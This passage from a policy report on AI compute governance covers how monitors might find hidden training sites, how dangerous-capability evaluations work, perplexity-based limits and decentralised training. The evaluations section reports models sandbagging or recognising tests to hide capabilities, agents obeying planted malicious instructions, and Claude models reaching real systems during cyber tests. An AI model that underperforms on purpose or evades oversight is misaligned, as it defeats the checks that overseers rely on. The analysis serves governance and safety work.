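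Legal protection for whistleblowers is also uneven. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for managing serious safety risks, which leaves out most builders and suppliers. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules, which can cover contractors' and suppliers' staff, to reports of breaches of the act. Neither law offers a reward or requires companies to declare their computing sites. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. It was still pending in November 2026, after an attempt to fast-track it in September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

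Laws like these are little help if an employer or a government watches its staff closely. A camera behind the desk or spyware on the computer can expose even encrypted messages. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require relevant employees to visit a building secured by the monitors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees could also check parts of their employer's declarations that relate to their own work, since someone may notice a false statement without knowing about the whole violation.

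An employer might send impostors, but any of them could then reveal the deception. Large companies would be harder to cover. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so monitors would have to choose whom to invite. Rewards might also encourage false accusations, which is a reason to pay only after independent confirmation.

Reports from insiders may become rarer as AI takes over more engineering work and fewer people know what a data centre is doing, though some people would probably still have to build and maintain the site and decide what to run there.

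### Money, trade records and inspections

A 50-megawatt computing site would cost about $1.9 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, and that investigators could compare the payments with customs records. In the early 2010s, one bank's report helped uncover an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million.

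A buyer could use shell companies, buy older chips or obtain locally made chips, which would not appear in customs records. The buyer could also forge its accounts, though a whistleblower in the finance department might expose the forgery. At the same cost per megawatt, a site with 300 H100s would cost roughly $15 million, which many companies could spend without attracting attention.

Inspectors can follow up a suspicion by entering a building. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which a member state can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. The New START treaty, which has expired, gave the United States and Russia a more limited right to 18 inspections a year each, mainly to count missiles, bombers and their warheads. Inspectors could use similar visits to count chips and check their serial numbers.

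At 18 inspections a year, visiting all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database once would take more than five years. Inspectors would therefore have to save some visits for places that other evidence made suspicious. They might also need the right to search an area, because a tip may not include an address. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres.

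An operator with a few days' warning might remove the chips, but would have more trouble removing the cooling equipment and heavy power cables. A state could also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what was inside. Other states would still have to decide how to respond.

### Combining the evidence

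Suppose three layers each miss half of all hidden sites. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same site is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Together they miss one site in eight and find the other seven. Six such layers would miss only one in 64.

The result is much worse if the layers share a blind spot. Suppose that a quarter of hidden sites are invisible to all of them, perhaps because small, loyal teams run the sites on military bases. Each layer could still miss half of the total by missing that quarter and a third of the remaining sites. The chance that three layers all miss a site would then be

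0.25 + 0.75 × (1/3)^3 ≈ 0.28

That is more than twice the earlier figure. Even six layers would miss about 25 percent of sites, because no layer of this kind can detect that quarter. Monitors would do better with one new source that could detect sites inside the bases.

The detection layers that rely on people share a weakness. A project could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews by keeping its staff small, carefully chosen and under constant surveillance, which would also make it hard for foreign intelligence agencies to infiltrate. Satellite analysts and financial investigators may depend on the same leads, and both struggle to detect small sites. But attempts to hide a site can help the monitors, since putting a data centre underground means hiring more contractors who could reveal it.

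### Hobbyists, companies and states

A hobby network that pools home computers has no special building, large power connection or big purchase for monitors to find. But it has to recruit participants, often in public, so a monitor could join. Baker and colleagues expect the layers based on people to remain useful even against networks of thousands of consumer devices, because so many people would have to take part. A closed group of friends would be much harder to detect but would have far less compute, unless its members were unusually rich.

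Monitors have the best chance of finding undeclared sites when companies run them. Employees can leave and talk, banks and suppliers keep records, and a court can impose a fine large enough to fund a reward. A company that secretly tried to match the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need about $55 billion and, at Colossus 2's density, about 1.4 gigawatts of power, which is more than Epoch AI estimates for any single site operating today. Even if the company divided the chips among many sites, it could hardly hide the purchases and the staff. But a company that wanted only 300 chips for a dangerous biological model could put them in an ordinary building and tell only a dozen people. Monitors would then depend on a report from one of those people or from a chip seller who became suspicious.

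A government can keep secret the power and bank records that monitors would use against a company. It can also punish informants and put a site on a military base that inspectors cannot enter. It would still have trouble hiding the construction of a frontier-scale site and the purchase of so many chips. Public trackers can also study sites in less open countries. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre in China.

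To find a small state programme, monitors would have little to rely on except foreign intelligence and defectors. Other countries could encourage defectors by offering them asylum. The International Atomic Energy Agency has likewise often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself.

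## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Monitors who find a secret site do not know what the model trained there can do. Evaluators can find out by testing the model if someone gives it to them. Their tests can also reveal a dangerous model that was trained with too little compute for anyone to notice. Compute is a weak guide to capability, even for the leading developers' models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold in California's law, and many took far less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in December, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

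### From a feared harm to a decision

To evaluate a model for a dangerous capability, evaluators first identify a particular harm, who might cause it and what they would find difficult. They choose tasks that represent the difficult parts. Then, in a step called elicitation, they try to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by switching off its safeguards, giving it tools and allowing it many attempts. Finally, they compare the result with a threshold, preferably set in advance, and the developer or a regulator decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

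Hong and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They studied the risk that someone without laboratory training might use a chatbot to help make a virus. In the summer of 2025, they had 153 novices attempt five practical tasks in a real laboratory, rather than giving the models an exam. Together the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the novices to have access to AI models and the internet, and the rest to have only the internet.

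About 5.2 percent of the group with AI finished the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it. That is about four people and five, respectively, and the difference is not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, though chance could explain the gap. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

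The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that a trial of this size had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate.

Hong and colleagues had no threshold to apply because they were not deciding whether to release a model, but a developer would need one. If the developer had promised to hold back any model that doubled a novice's chance of success, the middle estimate of a 1.4-fold increase would allow release, but the upper end of the range would not. The decision would depend on how much uncertainty the developer was willing to accept.

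Newer models may help more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2026 letter that the company had seen concerning results in trials of biological assistance and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. He did not say in the letter how large the effect in the trials was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter.

Laboratory trials are also slow. About six months passed between the end of this one and its publication, and developers released stronger models in the meantime. Most evaluations therefore use written questions or simulated tasks, which are quicker but easier to get wrong. Anthropic has warned that scores can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Tests with a single question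 can also miss a user who reaches harmful information over several messages.

### Who tests models now

Developers usually test first, because they have the model before anyone else and can run it without safeguards. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described an international network of such institutes from ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, and the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, although it had committed to founding an institute. Belfield proposed that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a developer may release a model. If the results were poor, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

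Independent evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, also work with the leading companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part, and METR could hardly have done the work without them.

Testing open-weight models requires no such cooperation, since anyone can download them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material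 they were working with.

The 94 percent figure measures willingness to help, and a willing model may still give useless answers. CAISI tested ability separately. In software engineering and cybersecurity, where the gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek was therefore behind the frontier, but a comparison with American models cannot show whether a model has passed a fixed dangerous level. For open-weight models, ability matters more than willingness, because users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. By the time an outside tester finds a problem, people may already have copies that nobody can recall.

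### When the developer is small

This network developed around a few large companies. Belfield assumed that regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest, because no start-up, academic group or open-source project could afford a frontier training run. He wrote that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms or distributed training changed that.

A small developer whose model falls below the legal training thresholds has no duty under those rules to test it for dangerous capabilities. It may also lack the expertise, since biological evaluations need specialists in both biology and measurement, and a company with a dozen engineers may have neither. Government institutes could offer to test the model for free, but they would first have to know about it.

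Evaluators probably would not hear about a model that its developer never published. A group that trained a biological model for its own use could keep it on a few machines, with no customers to complain about it and no public version to download. The group would presumably run its own tests to see whether the model worked. Evaluators would then depend on the people who track chips, customers and hidden sites, and those monitors have the most trouble with training runs this small.

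Voluntary testing also depends on honesty. A developer could give evaluators a weaker version of the model, or instruct the model to perform badly on dangerous tasks. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report mentions deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, both on human instructions and on the model's own initiative.

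Even an honest test result can go out of date when someone changes the model or builds a better system around it. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate attack system on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in the autumn of 2025. Once people know how to build such a system, the method spreads freely, and using it costs far less than training a new model. Extra inference can also change how models rank. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks when it used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

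Restricted data are harder for evaluators to account for. In some research, specialised data improved a model's performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. A tester without the data cannot measure that improvement, and few developers could lawfully obtain material such as classified work on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues think this problem is limited to the few actors who hold such material, mostly governments.

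They suggest that evaluators measure what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the model's absolute limit. For a smaller actor, the resources might be five people and a rented cluster for three months. If the evaluators assumed too little skill or money, the model would pass even though a real group could get dangerous capabilities out of it. They would also have to repeat the test as tools improved. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for new misuse and respond, but nobody can do this for a copy on a stranger's computer.

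### Incident reports and shared results

Tests before release miss some problems, so monitors also need to learn from what goes wrong later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that this can take a lot of work. In four cases, Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

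Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and it disclosed them in July 2026. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four.

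Preparing for outside review exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search before the reviewers had read anything. All four evaluations came from the same partner, so a quick warning could have helped any other developer who used that partner's tests. But Anthropic had kept its transcripts and could afford to have a model read millions of them, whereas a small developer may have no logs to search. A developer below California's training threshold also has no duty to report incidents to the state.

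Sharing test results could save small developers some of the work. If a government institute has tested an open-weight model, a company that builds on it can start from those results and test only what its own fine-tuning might have changed. Evaluators could also warn one another about new ways to get dangerous help from a model, so that each could try them on other models. They would have to share these methods confidentially, because attackers could use them too. None of this would affect a developer who wants the dangerous capability and doesn't intend to report anything.

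### What a passed test proves

A model that completes a dangerous task has the capability, but a failed attempt shows only that the evaluators did not draw it out with the methods, tools and time they had. How reassuring a failed attempt is depends on how often the tests catch models that are dangerous.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the tests pass every harmless model and catch 80 percent of the dangerous ones. Then 20 dangerous models pass along with 900 harmless ones, so about 2 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If some dangerous models recognised the tests and hid their capabilities, so that the tests caught only 30 percent, the share would rise to about 7 percent. Nobody knows the true detection rate. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise evaluations more often than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

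Few companies have opened their safety reasoning to as much outside criticism as Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) that the company has not noticed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

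Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the overall risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples omitted from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

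An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. It has to be made again for each better model, and evaluators need to notice when it stops being true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows how easily evaluators could disagree about when that happens. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from AI doing its own research and development had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

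The terms of the October review were also restrictive. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or stopped publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Later that month, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

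Even when evaluators get better access, the public may not see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that evaluators' access still depends on company policy. If a company this closely examined cannot confidently rule out misalignment, a small developer's own statement that its model passed some tests deserves much less weight.

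### Perplexity as a trigger for limits

Since tests of particular dangers are slow and disputed, some developers would like a simpler measurement that could trigger limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

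Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave the tokens that actually came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, the geometric average of these probabilities is about 37 percent, compared with about 47 percent at 0.76.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a portion of the company's own code kept out of training, and that GPT-4 scored about 0.91. It also reports that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in monitoring their models.

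Developers could reach the next range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate, but less than five months at the newer one.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that a fixed limit on perplexity would go out of date more slowly than a fixed limit on FLOP. If a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of chips, the model's perplexity usually falls, but its training compute does not reflect the improvement.

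Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued against basing a limit on loss. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. IT之家 lists the figures he used for OpenAI's models, along with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
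|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily game the measure by keeping its base model just short of the limit and putting the remaining effort into reinforcement learning. He warns that flawed rewards at that stage can teach models to chase scores or pursue unintended aims, so a cap on loss might encourage the riskier form of training.

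OpenAI had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

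His figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one against OpenAI's full proposal, which already includes other measurements. Evaluators could still use an unexpected fall in loss to decide when to look for abilities nobody has thought to test.

Either scheme would mainly constrain developers who agree to take part. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether the makers of open-weight models would accept a cap. If they did not, a pause among the leaders would give smaller actors time to catch up with the frontier. Outsiders could at least measure an open-weight base model's perplexity on a text they had kept secret. But a small model trained on biological sequences would predict computer code so badly that it would come nowhere near the cap, and it could still help someone make a weapon.

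## Training one model across many small sites

So far, monitors searching for a large training run have been able to look for large buildings. Newer methods let distant sites train one model together over ordinary internet connections. A smaller actor could use these methods to pool chips with other people, or to spread its own chips across several small buildings.

### Why distance is a problem

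A large training run divides its work among many chips. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each batch, every group calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how that parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical. To do this, they have to exchange their full gradients after every batch.

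Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example of how long this would take over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 updates. If each number takes up 32 bits, sending one gradient and receiving the average at 60 million bits per second would take

2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds

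or about eight days. All 235,000 exchanges would take more than 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters. Connections inside a data centre are thousands of times faster, so developers have kept their chips close together.

### Averaging less often

Sites can avoid most of this delay by exchanging results less often. The best-known way to do so is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

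1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own data, for many steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the shared model and start again.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θ_r is the copy at site r after training alone, and there are R sites, the new shared model is

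θ_new = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ (θ − θ_r)

where α sets how far the model moves. If α is 1, the new model is simply the average of all the copies.

Douillard and colleagues found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance, which cuts communication 500-fold. In the DeepSeek example, the exchanges would then take just over ten years instead of 5,000.

The copies drift apart while they train alone, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The loss grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, n copies would need

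1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much compute as a single copy to reach the same performance. For 10,000 copies that is about six times as much. This is a long extrapolation from eight.

Developers also compress what the sites send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest numbers out of every 4,096. Each number took 14 bits instead of the usual 32, with two for a rough value and 12 for its position. Together, these steps reduced the data sent about 146-fold (64 × 32/14). Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round. Other methods send one part of the model while the chips continue training, so the chips rarely have to wait.

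All these methods require each site to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Model parallelism avoids this by giving each computer only some of the model's layers. The computers have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, but in larger models they send less data relative to the arithmetic they do, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data and quadruples the arithmetic. In June 2026 the company Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters across thousands of chips of different kinds, including some in gaming computers, according to *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a Fair Observer article by an advocate of the approach.

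Reinforcement learning is even better suited to scattered computers. Most of them only have to generate attempts at a problem, which they can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group uses the results to update it. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters built on an existing one. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, and it is unclear whether the scattered training was the cause.

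Epoch AI concludes that developers could probably combine such methods to train a frontier-sized model over the internet, although nobody has tested the combination at that scale. It thinks the number of chips they would have to gather is a bigger obstacle.

### One owner or many contributors

The same methods work for both multi-site and decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers often confuse the two kinds of training, although each creates different problems for monitors.

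Leading developers already train models across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Electricity is a major reason to continue. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a future run that would use 10 gigawatts, which few places could supply. A company could divide the run among ten one-gigawatt sites connected by dedicated optical fibre. Each site would still be larger than almost any AI data centre today, so analysts could easily see it in satellite images.

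A smaller actor's sites could be much harder to notice, but they would still have one owner, who has to buy the chips, pay the staff and coordinate the work. An investigator who found one site could trace the others through its payments or employees, and a court could order the owner to stop.

In decentralised training there may be no such owner, and Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could keep training by replacing any computer that dropped out. Present networks are easier to interrupt. The Covenant-72B run depended on a validator, a program that chose whose work to include, and on storage from the American company Cloudflare. The authorities could have intervened at either point.

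*Democratizing AI*, from the start-up Nous Research, describes a network called Psyche that would be harder to stop. Its participants exchange results directly, and the program that coordinates them runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Nous Research intends the network to resist censorship, but training pauses if too few participants remain, so the authorities could still interrupt a run by persuading or forcing enough of them to leave.

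Decentralised networks are also unusually easy to observe, because they need to attract outside participants. Psyche shows its current runs on a public website. Anyone with suitable chips could join the Covenant run, and every participant held a full copy of the model. A government institute could therefore have joined and tested the model for dangerous capabilities during training, which it could not do with a secret project inside one company.

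### What these networks have trained

Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1 in 2024, using up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Unlike INTELLECT-1, which accepted only approved contributors, Covenant-72B was open to anyone who could provide at least eight B200s. It paid contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. The validator checked the work by testing whether each contribution reduced the model's errors on small samples of data. It also compared the improvement on the contributor's assigned data with the improvement on other data, to catch participants who had copied someone else's work. At least 70 contributors took part over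 the run, with an average of about 17 in each round.

Covenant-72B's communication methods kept its chips busy about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model. Each Covenant-72B round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

Lidin and colleagues tested both models and several others on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The compute figures in the table were calculated with the formula 6ND.

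| Model | Parameters | Where it trained | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Over the internet | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| K2 | 65 billion | Conventional cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | Conventional cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

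Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, with little more than half the compute, though on some other tests it did slightly worse than the two conventional models. Its performance shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model, which the earlier runs had left in doubt. It does not prove that training across many sites is as efficient as training in one place, because Covenant-72B and Llama 2 70B used different data, and data quality may explain much of the result.

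Consilience, which Nous Research trained on Psyche, scored no better than guessing. Nous Research had planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, but the version in the table had been trained on only 1.2 trillion. The full run would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as Covenant-72B.

Several later projects have advertised more parameters than Covenant-72B, but their training runs were not necessarily larger, because compute also depends on the number of tokens. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters that the company Macrocosmos split among single A100 chips in five American data centres. It trained at about 65 percent of the speed that the same chips would have reached side by side. The run was only a test of the system, and the company stopped it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. It used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly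 1/700 of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer on the Bittensor network demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines in May 2026. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, and it began training the model again in public in March 2026. Neither parameter count is evidence that the run used more compute than Covenant-72B's.

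The part of Bittensor that produced Covenant-72B has not yet finished a larger model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for a much bigger model after the original team had left. The model released in August, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I*, has 10 billion parameters. Participants had competed for 70 days to improve on the best version so far.

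### The distance to the frontier

*ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) compares the roughly 160 chips used to train Covenant-72B with the tens or hundreds of thousands that leading developers use. Colossus 2 now contains 550,000 recent Nvidia chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, about 3,400 times as many as Covenant-72B used. Covenant-72B's training began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, and its developers announced the finished model almost six months later. Epoch AI estimates that a leading data centre has an effective speed of about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, it could do Covenant-72B's training computation in 26 minutes.

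Even a modest budget can buy more compute than these networks have gathered. The nonprofit Open Athena is training an open model on chips from a single donation by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports 23 billion active parameters per token and 18 trillion tokens of training data. These figures imply about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, five times as much as Covenant-72B used.

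A model of Covenant-72B's size also could have been trained without a distributed network. The reported round times imply about 80 days of continuous training. Cruz estimates that eight B200s rent for about $50 an hour, so one company could have rented the same equipment for that period for about $1.6 million. Prime Intellect itself used a conventional cluster to train INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to its earlier models.

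### Could the networks catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up after t years, where

20^t = 1,000 × 5^t

so t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4, or about 5.0 years. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half. The loss from averaging would delay this further. If the network had 10,000 copies and needed six times as much compute for the same result, it would take about 6.3 years.

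The calculation assumes that networks can keep growing very fast. In five years the frontier would grow about 3,000-fold, so the networks would have to grow about three-million-fold to reach it. Epoch AI used two existing networks to judge whether this was plausible.

One was folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. In 100 days, a network of that size could perform

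2.43 × 10^18 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about half the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. The real figure would probably be lower, because this estimate assumes that every computer trains at full speed. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is very different work. Folding@home could give each volunteer a separate simulation, whereas computers training one model have to keep combining their results.

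The other comparison was Bitcoin, whose participants had equipment worth about $30 billion. That equipment cannot train AI models, but the same money would pay for a data centre of about one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that such a data centre could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin grew so large because it paid its participants. An AI network would need a similar source of income, because without one its contributors could earn more by renting their chips to ordinary customers.

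From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs might grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, which is far short of three million. Even if frontier runs grew only 2.6-fold a year, the rate for total AI computing capacity, the networks would have to grow about 25,000-fold to catch up. The world has plenty of compute, some of it idle, but a few large companies own most of it and have little reason to lend it to a competitor. They can also adopt any useful new method themselves. Epoch AI therefore doubts that decentralised networks will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

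Growth since INTELLECT-1 supports this doubt. Covenant-72B came roughly 15 months later and used about eight times as much compute. That is growth of about fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier, so the gap would never close at that rate. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20-fold rate is also high in large part because the first decentralised runs were tiny.

A network has better prospects if it only has to match an existing model. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, took about 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, which is within the range that Epoch AI considers possible. A network that gathered this much compute would still need good data, reinforcement learning and skilled people to produce a comparable model. But the existing model would not improve while the network grew, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to match it.

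### Phones and home computers

Specialised AI chips are scarce, but several billion people own a phone or computer. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, considers whether someone could use these devices to get around a US-China agreement to limit AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the scenario estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. That would be hundreds of millions of devices, whereas the volunteer computing project Folding@home had about 5 million processors at its peak.

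Astral Codex Ten argues that not even the Chinese government could secretly enlist as many consumer devices as a frontier training run would need. The estimate of that number is rough, because phones have little memory and slow connections, and nobody has trained a large model on them. But a secret run would be realistic only if the estimate were far too high.

The margin could shrink if factories began producing many more devices, or much faster ones. Under the scenario's proposal, governments would act when consumer computing seems likely to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. They could limit production through tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI, and neither measure would require people to have a licence for a laptop.

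The estimate is less reassuring for a smaller run. If the number of devices fell in proportion to the compute, a run with a thousandth of the frontier run's compute would need only a few hundred thousand devices, or 0.005 to 0.01 percent of the total, which is fewer than Folding@home attracted. Such a run would be about the size of Covenant-72B's, so its organisers could also rent the chips.

### What monitors can still look for

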